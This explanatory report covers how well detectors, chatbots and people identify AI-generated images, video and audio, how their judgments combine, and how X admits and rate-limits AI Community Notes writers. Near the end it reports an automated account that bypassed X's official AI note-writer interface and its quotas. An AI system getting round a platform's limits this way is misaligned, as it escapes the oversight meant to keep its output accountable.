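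Wrong labels can't plausibly explain the detectors' decline over time either. About 80 percent of the "AI-generated" labels from late 2025 would have to be wrong to account for all of RINE's decline, and about 39 percent to account for all of Gemma 3's.

Gemma 3 helped label the images it was later tested on. This could favour it, since images it tends to classify as synthetic were more likely to end up in the synthetic half. But the same bias should have lowered its false positive rate by keeping such images out of the authentic half, and Gemma 3 still has the highest false positive rate of the six. Its labels were also based on the note, which probably influenced them more than the image did. The bias is probably small, though I would not read much into Gemma 3's lead in detecting synthetic images.

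A bigger problem is that the set included only AI-generated images that someone had already recognised as such. Fakes that fool people may well be harder for software to detect too, in which case the measured true positive rates are overestimates. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found this pattern on video for one vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It flagged 49.9 percent of generated clips overall, but only 34.3 percent of those that five human reviewers had all taken for real, after adjusting for which generators made them.

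The vision-language models' training data may have included some of the older pictures, or similar ones, as Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the models' decline could therefore reflect less familiar images rather than better generators. A volunteer checking a picture made yesterday faces the same problem either way, because no model has been trained on that picture.

### Newer models on images that fooled people

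None of the six systems is among the strongest of late 2026. The most recent test of newer ones is in *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 authentic photographs of similar subjects. Many of the AI images came from fact-checking sites, and each had published evidence of AI involvement, such as the original photograph or an admission by its creator. The researchers did not use any detector to choose the images.

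The table shows six of the 24, including the best general vision-language model, the best one trained for forensic work (UniGenDet) and the best conventional specialised detector (B-Free). Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of authentic images classified as authentic, so it can be compared with the accuracy in the CONVEX test.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
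|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.00% | 1.57% | 79.22% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.33% | 3.13% | 77.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.33% | 5.80% | 75.77% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.50% | 1.72% | 69.39% |
| UniGenDet | 45.00% | 9.56% | 67.72% |
| B-Free | 36.33% | 3.13% | 66.60% |

The big change is in false positives. At these rates, if one image in twenty on a feed is synthetic, about 67 percent of Gemini-3.8-Flash's flags would be correct, compared with 16 percent for a detector like GPT-5-mini. If one in a hundred is synthetic, about 28 percent of Gemini-3.8-Flash's flags would be correct.

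Those figures are probably too good. B-Free, which was in both tests with the same threshold, wrongly flagged 27.81 percent of the authentic pictures from X but only 3.13 percent of the photographs in this test. About 89 percent of these photographs came from five news sites, so they are likely to be cleaner than the screenshots and recompressed copies that circulate on X. Gemini-3.8-Flash would probably also raise more false alarms on X.

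B-Free was run in both tests, so it allows a rough comparison of models across them. GPT-5-mini beat it by 7.5 points in the CONVEX test, and Gemini-3.8-Flash beat it by 12.6 points in this one. The larger margin suggests some progress, although the second set also includes edited images. Yu and colleagues ran the general models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models or settings might do better. Even so, at least three-quarters of the 24 systems answered "real" on 222 of the 600 fakes.

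Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems correctly classified both the edited photograph and the original. Across 20 such pairs, the best system, Gemini-3.8-Flash, classified both images correctly in only eight.

Adding a conventional detector to a general model often doesn't improve results. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini-3.8-Flash missed, but a second detector also adds its own false alarms. When an image was flagged if either system flagged it, the pair did better than the general model alone in 35 of 80 combinations.

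High scores on older benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector will work on images and video in circulation. One detector that the researchers trained averaged 95 percent balanced accuracy on eight other image collections but 60.55 percent on this one. Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the detector often gave authentic photographs higher scores than fakes.

Earlier field tests found the same gap. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee et al., 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, including posts with community notes. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic file higher than a random authentic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent. Open-source detectors had scored between 87 and 100 percent on the datasets in their original papers, but none exceeded 63 percent here. The best commercial image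 detector did much better. It caught 71 percent of the fakes, and 99 percent of its flags were right, though these figures are for pictures with faces, in a set where well over half of the images were fake.

Lin and colleagues found that paid tools generally did better than free ones on political fakes. The best academic and government detectors reached AUCs of 74.78 percent on images and 73.67 percent on video. The researchers considered these scores too low for the public to use the detectors directly.

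### Video

Detection has so far been no easier for video than for single images, even though a video detector can also check whether objects move consistently from frame to frame. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, the best commercial video detector was 78 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for the best image detector. The open-source detectors did worse on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, or in which someone had altered an object or the background. Most video detectors are designed for manipulations that last the whole video and affect only faces.

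Liang and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test, though on clips they generated themselves, which never circulated. They took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and used nine video generators to continue each one from its first frame. The average AUC of seven specialised detectors ranged from 43.9 to 57.3 percent depending on the generator, and for several generators it was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the general models, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4 percent. Its accuracy ranged from 74.5 percent on clips from LTX, an open-source generator, to 54.3 percent on clips from Seedance 2.0, a commercial one.

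Skyra, a vision-language model trained to spot generated video, did much better than the other detectors when its instructions gave the time of each frame. It reached 74.5 percent on the clips that had fooled all five reviewers, but only 53.7 percent when the researchers gave frame numbers instead. Skyra had apparently learned to rely more on the timing of the frames than on what they showed, which is the kind of shortcut that B-Free's training data was meant to prevent.

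The same researchers then re-encoded a sample of the videos, reduced the resolution and frame rate, and added a news-style badge to imitate what happens to a clip as people repost it. Across five set-ups of the models trained for this task, the average true positive rate fell from 46.0 to 1.4 percent, because the models labelled almost everything real. Re-encoding alone brought the rate down to 29.9 percent, and adding only the badge reduced it to 14.0 percent, a surprisingly large effect given that the scene was the same.

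People who want to avoid detection can deliberately make the kinds of changes to a file that reposting makes by accident. Lin and colleagues found that simple manipulations could fool all the detectors they evaluated, especially on video. A "real" result on a much-copied clip is therefore very weak evidence that the clip is authentic, and it is better to look for the earliest upload and test that.

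Searching the web is another way to check a video, and it is closer to what a fact-checker does. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on 222 manipulated videos and let them search for related footage. The best model, GPT-5.5, fully explained what was false in 43.24 percent of the videos. It identified 98.91 percent of the false details in videos that spliced real footage to exaggerate or play down an event, but only 11 to 17 percent for the three kinds of AI manipulation.

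This contrast is partly built into the test, because the researchers kept an AI-made fake only if two leading models had failed to detect it from its appearance. Fully synthetic scenes are also harder to check in general because, unlike spliced footage, they have no original for a search to find. The model can only detect that no other footage of the event exists, which was one of Nick Waters's reasons for doubting the Pentagon picture.

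### Audio

Many misleading videos depend on a cloned voice, so the audio can matter as much as the picture. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, the best commercial audio detector was 89 percent accurate, the highest accuracy for any type of media. That figure is probably inflated because some of the labels used to score the detectors were based partly on commercial detectors' results. When the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of generation and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

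A detector can also be accurate on average but less accurate on some kinds of synthetic media. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports 94.5 percent accuracy for a detector on a broad set of samples, but only 83.7 percent on voices from the type of model that dominates open-source speech generation. In *VoxENES 2026* (2026), eight existing detectors did substantially worse on current voice generators than on older benchmarks.

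False alarms may be a more serious problem for audio than for images, because much ordinary speech passes through software that cleans it up. The detector in *AUDDT* (2025) wrongly flagged 82 percent of real recordings that had been through speech enhancement. It also did little better than chance on speech recorded outside a studio.

Detectors do much better on speech in circulation when they are trained on similar recordings. In *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 254 hours of real and fake speech from four media platforms. After training partly on these recordings, their detector had an average equal error rate of 3.54 percent, meaning that when its threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, it missed 3.54 percent of the fake speech and wrongly flagged the same share of the real speech. It may still do poorly on voices from a new generator that differ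 from its training data.

### A detector built by a platform

A platform has more material to train on than any outside researcher. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small vision-language model that Meta continually retrains on posts from its own platforms. The model detected 85.3 percent of AI-generated posts across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, with 88.6 percent precision. No general model in the tests on circulating images detected as large a share.

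The test was much easier, though. Meta's system classed a post as AI-generated if its text or comments contained terms such as "Midjourney" or "AI art", or if an earlier version of the model suggested such a term. The team then removed some doubtful groups of posts and built the test set in the same way as the training set. The result shows mainly that the model can find posts like those that people already describe as AI-generated. A convincing fake that nobody had questioned would probably have counted as authentic, so detecting it would have counted as an error.

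Even taken at face value, the error rate would produce many wrong flags at Meta's scale. About 15 percent of the training posts were AI-generated. If the test had the same mix, the model would wrongly flag about 2 percent of authentic posts, or roughly 19,000 per million, and it checks millions of posts a day. Meta used the results to show some users fewer posts from accounts that post a lot of AI-generated material. A few wrong flags do limited harm in that use, because the system adds up results for each account. A public label on a single news photograph would need to be much more reliable.

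### Watermarks and metadata

A provenance signal can identify a synthetic image that most detectors miss. After a hurricane in Jamaica, a synthetic aerial picture of a wrecked hospital circulated online. Sixteen of the 24 systems in WildAIGC-Bench classified it as real. The British fact-checker Full Fact reported that the picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's generators add to their images, and that the building didn't match the hospital's actual layout.

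The SynthID watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression, which metadata usually can't. Heavy alteration can weaken it. It works only if the generator added it and the person checking has the matching reader. Someone who runs an open-source generator on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out. It is harder to say how often watermarks survive on real platforms. WildAIGC-Bench can't be used to measure this, because a published watermark finding was one of the ways an image could qualify for the collection. Liang and colleagues leave the question for future work.

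Visible marks, such as the logo that OpenAI's Sora puts on its videos, are easier for everyone to read but also easier to remove. Yu and colleagues compared 126 fakes as posted with the same pictures cropped to remove the surrounding text and other material. On the 25 where cropping removed only a visible AI mark or disclosure, the general models' average true positive rate fell by 23 percentage points. On the 12 where it also removed text describing the supposed event, the rate fell by almost 45 points. Where it removed neither, the rate hardly changed. Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising synthetic images therefore comes from reading labels, which anyone can crop out before reposting.

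A positive result also needs interpretation. One image in the collection had a watermark and a disclosure that it was enhanced with AI. An enhancer may only sharpen a real photograph, or it may invent a face that was too blurred to see in the original, and readers can't tell from the watermark which it did. A note that says only "this image contains an AI watermark" could lead them to dismiss an event that really happened.

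The opposite mistake is to trust any file that has no mark. Lin and colleagues warn that when platforms label marked files, users may be falsely reassured about the rest, including crude edits made without AI. The risk grows as labels become more common, because people who are used to seeing them have more reason to assume that an unlabeled file is authentic.

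## Do people and detectors judge better together than apart?

People who see a detector's verdict usually judge better than people who don't, but often worse than the detector would have alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human–AI teams in general often do worse than the better of the two would alone. How well people and detectors judge together depends largely on how a platform combines their judgments.

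### When a combination can beat its parts

Researchers call it complementarity when people and a detector together are more accurate than either alone. This requires them to make different errors, because neither can correct the other on a picture that fools both. When they disagree, the combined judgment also has to be right often enough. If a person settles the disagreement after seeing the detector's result, they have to know when to trust the detector, which is a different skill from spotting synthetic images.

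Pooling removes the need for that skill. People and the machine judge separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Under the rule that Berger and colleagues tested, one person and the machine each judge a case. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This is a majority vote between two people and a machine, except that nobody consults the second person once the vote is settled. If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, then:

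accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

In the first term, the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, both people are right and the machine is wrong. In the third, the second person and the machine are right and the first person is wrong.

Two people can outvote the machine only when they agree, so pooling their votes with the machine's beats the machine alone only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the machine is. If each person is right 65 percent of the time, two who agree are right about 78 percent of the time, so pooling helps only if the machine's accuracy is below about 78 percent.

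People's and detectors' errors are not fully independent, since a blurry video is hard for both. On six datasets, including deepfake videos, skin cancer images and geopolitical forecasts, Berger and colleagues found that pooling human and machine judgments was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, but less accurate than the machine alone on all six. They conclude that the combination is most likely to beat both people and the machine when the two are about equally accurate and their errors are only weakly related.

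A platform can also run the two in sequence, so that people judge only what the detector flags, or the detector checks only what people find suspicious. This saves work, but the second stage can't recover anything the first one dropped.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Precision describes only the images a detector flags, so the next table also shows how many synthetic images GPT-5-mini would miss, based on its error rates on pictures from X. The table covers 10,000 images from a feed where 1 percent are synthetic, and 10,000 images that already have a note, where 16.3 percent are synthetic.

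| | Ordinary feed | Images with a note |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, flagged | 55 | 897 |
| Synthetic, missed | 45 | 733 |
| Authentic, wrongly flagged | 1,491 | 1,261 |
| Chance that a flagged image is synthetic | 3.6% | 42% |
| Chance that an unflagged image is synthetic | 0.5% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the error rates apply to both streams. That assumption is safer for the second column, because Chrysidis and colleagues measured the rates on images with notes. However, their test left out edited images, which count as authentic here.

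For an image with a note, either detector result could reasonably change how closely a volunteer examines the image, but neither establishes whether it is synthetic. The detector misses 45 percent of the synthetic images in both streams, so volunteers would never see those images if a platform sent them only flagged ones.

Adding a person's judgment changes the balance of errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the kinds of images that turn up in consumer disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts. They recognised 65.4 percent of the synthetic images and wrongly rejected 35.8 percent of the authentic ones. Suppose volunteers on X were equally accurate and their errors were independent of the detector's.

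| An image counts as synthetic if… | Synthetic images caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged | Precision among images with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| the detector flags it | 55% | 15% | 42% |
| one person flags it | 65% | 36% | 26% |
| both flag it | 36% | 5% | 57% |
| either flags it | 84% | 45% | 27% |
| at least two of two people and the detector flag it | 68% | 20% | 40% |

No rule is best in every column. Requiring both flags suits a public label best, though it misses almost two-thirds of the synthetic images. Accepting either flag would suit a list of pictures for volunteers to investigate. The figures for people and for the detector come from different sets of images, so the table only illustrates the trade-off.

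### A crowd that could see the model's answer

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of how people judge videos with a model's help in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*. Participants watched ten-second videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes in which software had altered or replaced a face. They rated how confident they were that each video was fake, saw the probability estimated by the model that had won a $1 million detection contest, and could then revise their answer. The researchers recruited 304 participants, and another 9,188 found the study's website themselves.

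The recruited participants who passed an attention check were right 66 percent of the time before seeing the model's estimate and 73 percent afterwards. The model was right on 80 percent of the same 50 videos, so a typical participant would have done better by copying it. The sample happened to favor the model, though, since its accuracy on the contest's full set of 4,000 videos was 65 percent.

Groups did better than individuals. The average of the recruited participants' unaided answers was right on 76 percent of the videos, and the same average for people who had found the website themselves was right on 80 percent. The averaged answers people gave after seeing the model's estimates outperformed both the model and the unaided crowd at every threshold for calling a video fake. This is encouraging for community notes, which also depend on many people's judgments, although these participants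 answered separately and gave a first answer before seeing the model's estimate.

The crowd and the model made different mistakes. The crowd was right on eight videos where the model was wrong or undecided, and the model was right on five to twelve where the crowd was wrong, depending on which participants the researchers counted. Both failed on only two videos.

The model's mistakes also misled people. After participants saw the model's estimate, their accuracy scores, which took account of their confidence, rose by an average of 10.4 percent on the 40 videos it had classified correctly and fell by 2.7 percent on the other ten. The effect was much larger for two extra deepfakes, of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, to which the model gave only a 2 and an 8 percent chance of being fake. The share of participants who identified the Kim video as fake fell from 56 to 34 percent, and the share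 for the Putin video fell from 70 to 55 percent.

Groh and colleagues suggest that people could use context, such as whether Kim speaks English, while the model had been trained on face swaps and may not have recognised a different technique that alters the lips. These two videos are closer to political misinformation than the other 50 because they show well-known people and the detector gave wrong answers with high confidence on a kind of manipulation that was new to it.

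Groh's participants also knew that half of the videos were fake, which people scrolling through a feed would not know. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who were not looking for deepfakes were right only 51 percent of the time. A contributor who already suspects a picture is more like Groh's participants, but someone has to become suspicious first.

### Advice or an independent vote

Groh's participants received the model's estimate as advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared advice with pooling on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, including decisions from Groh's experiment and judgments of news headlines. Pooling was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference came from how each method handled disagreements between the first person and the machine.

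| Share of disagreements that ended with the right answer | Advice | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| Machine wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. With pooling, the second person had no first answer to defend and didn't see the machine's, so they gave the same answer as the machine more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

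Pooling was more accurate overall than showing people the machine's answers as advice because the machines were right in 77 percent of cases. It was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the machine was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the machine was wrong. On those averages, the two methods would be equally accurate if the machine were right about 53 percent of the time. The accuracy of RINE, one of the specialised detectors tested on pictures from X, had fallen to 54 percent by late 2025, so pooling its answers would gain almost nothing over showing them as advice.

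Pooling also requires people who judge better than chance. Four of the datasets included versions in which the machine explained its advice. Pooling was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a test on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 percent of the time. The explanations did not consistently help people tell good advice from bad.

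On X, raters see a note's evidence before they judge it, so a detector's score in a note works as advice. A platform could instead pool judgments by asking raters whether the picture looks synthetic before showing them the score, and then combining the answers itself. This would take more volunteer time. In the ten datasets, the second person had to settle between 22 and 49 percent of cases.

### How good people are without help, and where their errors overlap with a model's

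*As good as chance*, a review of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, concluded that people are no better than chance at detecting deepfakes. Training may not help much. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy reached 62.2 percent in experiments that tried to improve it, but they questioned how much that would matter in practice. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports mixed results from such efforts.

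Combining volunteers' judgments with a detector's would often add little if the volunteers judged only by eye, but the best notes also use outside evidence. A contributor can look for the original photograph, a second witness or an official denial, while participants in these experiments usually have only the image or video. Laboratory results therefore probably underestimate what an experienced contributor can do, though they may be a fair guide to how well a rater judges a picture at a glance.

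People's accuracy also depends on the material. *Is this real?* found that a detector beat people on still images of faces, where people performed at chance, but people beat a different detector on video. The researchers suggest that movement gives people extra clues. On such material, people and detectors might complement each other if the less accurate of the two is not far less accurate than the other.

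Tan and colleagues gave four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same task as their human participants. Across 800 judgments of authentic photographs, the models never labeled one synthetic, but they missed most of the synthetic images from the better generators.

| Generator | Synthetic images that people recognised | Average for the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
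| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

Tan and colleagues found that people's errors and the models' errors were largely uncorrelated overall, which seems ideal for combining their judgments, but the table shows that the same generators were hard for both. The low correlation may be partly due to the authentic images, where people made many errors and the models made none. On images from the strongest generators, people were guessing and the models accepted nearly everything as real, so neither could do much to correct the other.

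*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Like people, 15 of the 19 models tested had more trouble with portraits from ChatGPT-4o than with those from Google's Imagen 3. Some of the difficulty evidently comes from the picture itself.

Newer models need less human help with clean portraits. GPT-5.6-sol was 92.8 percent accurate, compared with 88.5 percent for people in their twenties and 65.9 percent for people in their sixties. But it caught only 40.5 percent of WildAIGC-Bench's AI-generated and edited images, which had circulated online. The AI-generated portraits came from the July 2025 versions of two generators, and half the portraits in each person's test were authentic, so the portrait result is weak evidence of accuracy on a mixed feed.

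### Authentic pictures called synthetic

A system that encourages suspicion can also discredit real evidence. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected more than a third of the authentic photographs, including 51.3 percent of the authentic receipts. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, was at its most accurate on receipts, so a detector could prevent some of these mistakes if people trusted it on the kinds of image it judges well.

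Warnings can make people suspicious of authentic videos too. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers showed people five videos, one of them a deepfake, and told them that at least one was fake. Only 21.6 percent flagged the deepfake alone, while nearly half flagged more than one video. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70 percent of one group and 89 percent of another said they leaned towards "AI-generated" when they could not decide. In practice, both groups were less suspicious than that, accepting about 80 percent of the authentic images and missing many of the synthetic ones.

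AI models vary widely in how often they wrongly call authentic media AI-generated. The four models in the study by Tan and colleagues never did, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 68 percent of the authentic portraits in the study by Kim and colleagues. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI-generated portraits in its main run but wrongly flagged 22.7 percent of the authentic ones. Human participants' errors on the same portraits were much more balanced, with about 14 percent of authentic ones wrongly flagged and 15 percent of AI-generated ones missed. Someone who wants to dismiss an authentic photograph could therefore try different chatbots until one calls it fake.

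None of these studies measures how often a published note makes this mistake. The labelling errors in CONVEX give only a rough idea of the rate, because some may be edited images or mistakes by the labelling software rather than authentic photographs that a contributor wrongly called synthetic.

### When a note cites a chatbot

Chrysidis and colleagues found some reference to AI in 60.6 percent of notes on AI-generated images, but in most of these the writer only states that the picture is AI-generated. Only about one in ten notes on AI-generated images names a system. Grok accounts for 46.8 percent of the named systems in the image data, ahead of ChatGPT at 16 percent and Gemini at 14.5 percent. If Grok's share is the same in notes on AI-generated images, about 4 percent of those notes mention it, and not all of these cite it as evidence.

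At Grok 4.1 Fast's error rates on pictures from X, only about 32 percent of its "AI" verdicts on images with notes would be correct. Contributors presumably ask about pictures that already look odd, which would raise that share.

Asking a model the same question again can also change the answer. When Kim and colleagues gave models identical prompts on two occasions, 9.1 and 11.6 percent of the answers from two OpenAI models changed, compared with no more than 2 percent for the most stable models. A contributor could ask several times and link only to the reply that suits them, and raters would not see the others.

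The chatbot's explanation offers less support than it seems to. The models in that study often mentioned overly smooth skin or surfaces. Answers that mentioned smoothness were 24.4 percentage points more accurate than usual on AI-generated images, but 77.6 points less accurate on authentic ones. These answers mostly came with an "AI" verdict, whether or not it was correct. The models' explanations also expressed essentially no uncertainty, whereas 49.1 percent of the human participants said they had relied partly on feeling or intuition.

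A greater danger is that many people will rely on the same model. If 15 people are each right 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 89 percent of the time. But if each has a 50 percent chance of copying one chatbot, which is also right 65 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 68 percent. That is barely better than one person's accuracy, because when the chatbot is wrong, the majority is usually wrong too.

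Consulting several chatbots may not solve this, because Tan and colleagues found that their four models' errors were strongly correlated. A note that cites Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini may seem to have three independent sources even if all three have made the same mistake.

The bridging algorithm does not protect against this kind of error, because it discounts support that comes from only one side, and people on both sides may trust the same chatbot. If they do, their agreement raises the note's score whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Raters who spot the mistake could lose influence, since X gives more weight to people whose ratings match the eventual outcome.

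Crowds have always relied on shared sources. Augenstein and colleagues note that when volunteers in Wikipedia-style collaborations were faster than experts, it was often only because they could draw on existing professional fact-checks. A fact-checker may have found the original photograph or called a witness, and a reader can check that work. But a chatbot that has only analyzed the pixels adds a judgment without such evidence, and the reader has no good way to tell whether it is wrong.

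The main reply to these concerns is that a note needs more than a link to be published. Raters can open the link, find the chatbot's answer unconvincing and mark the note as unhelpful. The experiments give this some support, since people whose first answer was right kept it 80 percent of the time when the machine's was wrong. But those people had already formed their own answer. A rater on X sees the picture and the chatbot's verdict together, and may never form an independent view.

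It is still unclear whether raters reject such notes. Chrysidis and colleagues break down the ratings by type of media, not by whether the note cites a chatbot. The high share of Helpful verdicts on AI-generated video could mean that raters recognise good evidence or that they accept a chatbot's answer too easily. X publishes its notes and their status histories, so researchers could take images whose origin they can establish independently and compare the notes that link to a chatbot with those that don't.

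## How does X combine machine-written notes with human ratings?

Since September 2025, X has let AI accounts write whole notes. Previously, AI contributed only through chatbot links that volunteers pasted in. The change follows the principle, set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), that people and language models can both write notes, but only people decide which ones the public sees.

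Brad Miller and colleagues on X's Community Notes team published the fullest account of how this works, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, in September 2026. Most of its figures are from June. Because the team is writing about its own product, its description of the design is more trustworthy than its assessment of how well the design works.

### How a post reaches an AI note writer

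If an account posts a synthetic video of a missile hitting a well-known building, a human contributor can write a note on it straight away, but an AI note writer has to wait until the video appears in one of four feeds. X adds a post to these feeds only when users seem to doubt it. The clearest sign of doubt is a click on "Request a Community Note", where the user can also suggest a source. X also counts indirect signs, such as a reply asking "@grok is this true?", and considers how often a person's earlier requests led to Helpful notes.

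| Feed | Signal that puts a post there | Posts a day | Median age of posts | What a writer needs for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10.1 hours | Admission only |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, at most 10% rated Not Helpful |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | Same as Large |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | Same as Large, plus 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days |

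Posts appear in the XXL feed first and move into the smaller feeds as more people question them. A writer with access to XXL can therefore start hours earlier, and a tenth of the posts there are no more than nine minutes old. But most posts in XXL don't need a note, so X reserves the feed for writers with a good record.

About 27 percent of the posts that got a Helpful note from a human in June never appeared even in the XXL feed. The share is probably higher for convincing fakes. If nobody doubts the missile video, nobody requests a note or asks Grok about it, and no AI note writer sees it.

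### The admission test and the quota

People start by rating notes and can write them only once they have proved reliable, as *Request a Note* (2025) explains. AI note writers take a different test. The operator registers an X account with a verified email address and phone number, and the software submits practice notes. X then runs three automatic checks on the latest 50:

- At least 95 percent must have links that work.
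- At least 98 percent must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- At least 30 percent must score above the bottom fifth of Helpful notes on a model called ClaimOpinion, and no more than 30 percent may score below the bottom twentieth. ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

None of these checks establishes that a note is true or that the linked page supports it. ClaimOpinion is a fine-tuned version of DistilRoBERTa, a small text-only model, so it can't process images. The test screens out broken and abusive software, while human raters judge accuracy. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those remain active. Five failed on ClaimOpinion. The rest either never submitted 50 notes or passed and then published nothing.

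After admission, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)

X calculates this over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that it doesn't penalize a writer for choosing posts that few people saw.

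A writer whose last 100 notes include 25 rated Helpful, 5 rated Not Helpful and 70 undecided has a hit rate of (25 − 5) / 100, or 20 percent, which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. If raters then rated five of the undecided notes Not Helpful, the hit rate would fall to 15 percent and the allowance to 200.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
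| 20% or more | 500 |

Two further rules can lower a writer's daily limit. A writer can't exceed five times its average daily output over the past 30 days, so if the writer in the example had been averaging 20 notes a day, its limit would be 100 rather than 500. If raters found at least eight of a writer's last ten decided notes Not Helpful, its limit drops to two notes a day.

AI note writers have to meet a much higher standard than people do. Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4 percent are Helpful and 9.0 percent Not Helpful, for a hit rate of about 1.4 percent. An AI note writer with that record could submit up to five notes a day.

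The quota applies to each account, though, and one operator can run several. X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, submitted at least 40,000 notes in 28 days, or more than 1,400 a day, so it must have used at least three accounts. Miller and colleagues confirm that it has several, which they say lets them try out new features while keeping a stable version running. (The developer documentation from X gives a limit of 250 requests a day, and its quickstart guide says that only test notes are allowed. Both are probably out of date.)

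Some bots avoid these rules. Columbia Journalism Review describes an account called Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe that bypassed the official interface for AI note writers and wrote more than 50,000 notes in a year, mostly warnings about deceptive websites.

### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer wrote 52 percent of the notes that reached Helpful status in June. Miller and colleagues say it runs outside the company's internal systems and has the same access as any other AI note writer.

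Its first component, the Notable Post Model, is a small neural network that predicts whether a post will earn a Helpful note from anyone. Its inputs include the post's text, its likes and views, the author's followers and history of notes, and whether the post includes media. None of the listed inputs describes what the media show. The model would be likely to predict a Helpful note for the missile video if the video was spreading fast from an account that had drawn notes before.

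The model does not filter the Small feed, but it drops 83 percent of the posts in the XXL feed. This saves a lot of work but loses some posts that deserved a note. Before filtering, the XXL feed contained 73.4 percent of the posts on which a human wrote a Helpful note, and the filter reduced that share to 55.8 percent.

Two versions of Grok then research the post. Grok 4.20 has a long prompt. CN Grok has a shorter one because X has trained it further on Community Notes data, and it also receives the sources users suggested most often. Both can search the web and X, open links, and retrieve images and video. Either can decline to write a note if the post seems accurate or there is too little evidence. Each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.

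The remaining drafts go to a set of filters called rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector, another customised version of Grok, does its own research and predicts whether raters will approve the note. It is more lenient when many users have requested a note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures to avoid repeating past mistakes. The Screenshot Rejector checks the sources of notes on posts with media.

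Most drafts fail. In June, the writers drafted notes for 76,787 posts in the XXL feed, and the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 of them (12 percent). If both writers' drafts for a post pass, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok, and on a random tenth of posts it may also submit the other.

Human raters see purple text that identifies the note as AI-generated. X runs their ratings through the same bridging algorithm it uses for other notes. Raters have caught errors that software missed. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was already serving a second term when the note was written. Raters kept the note from appearing.

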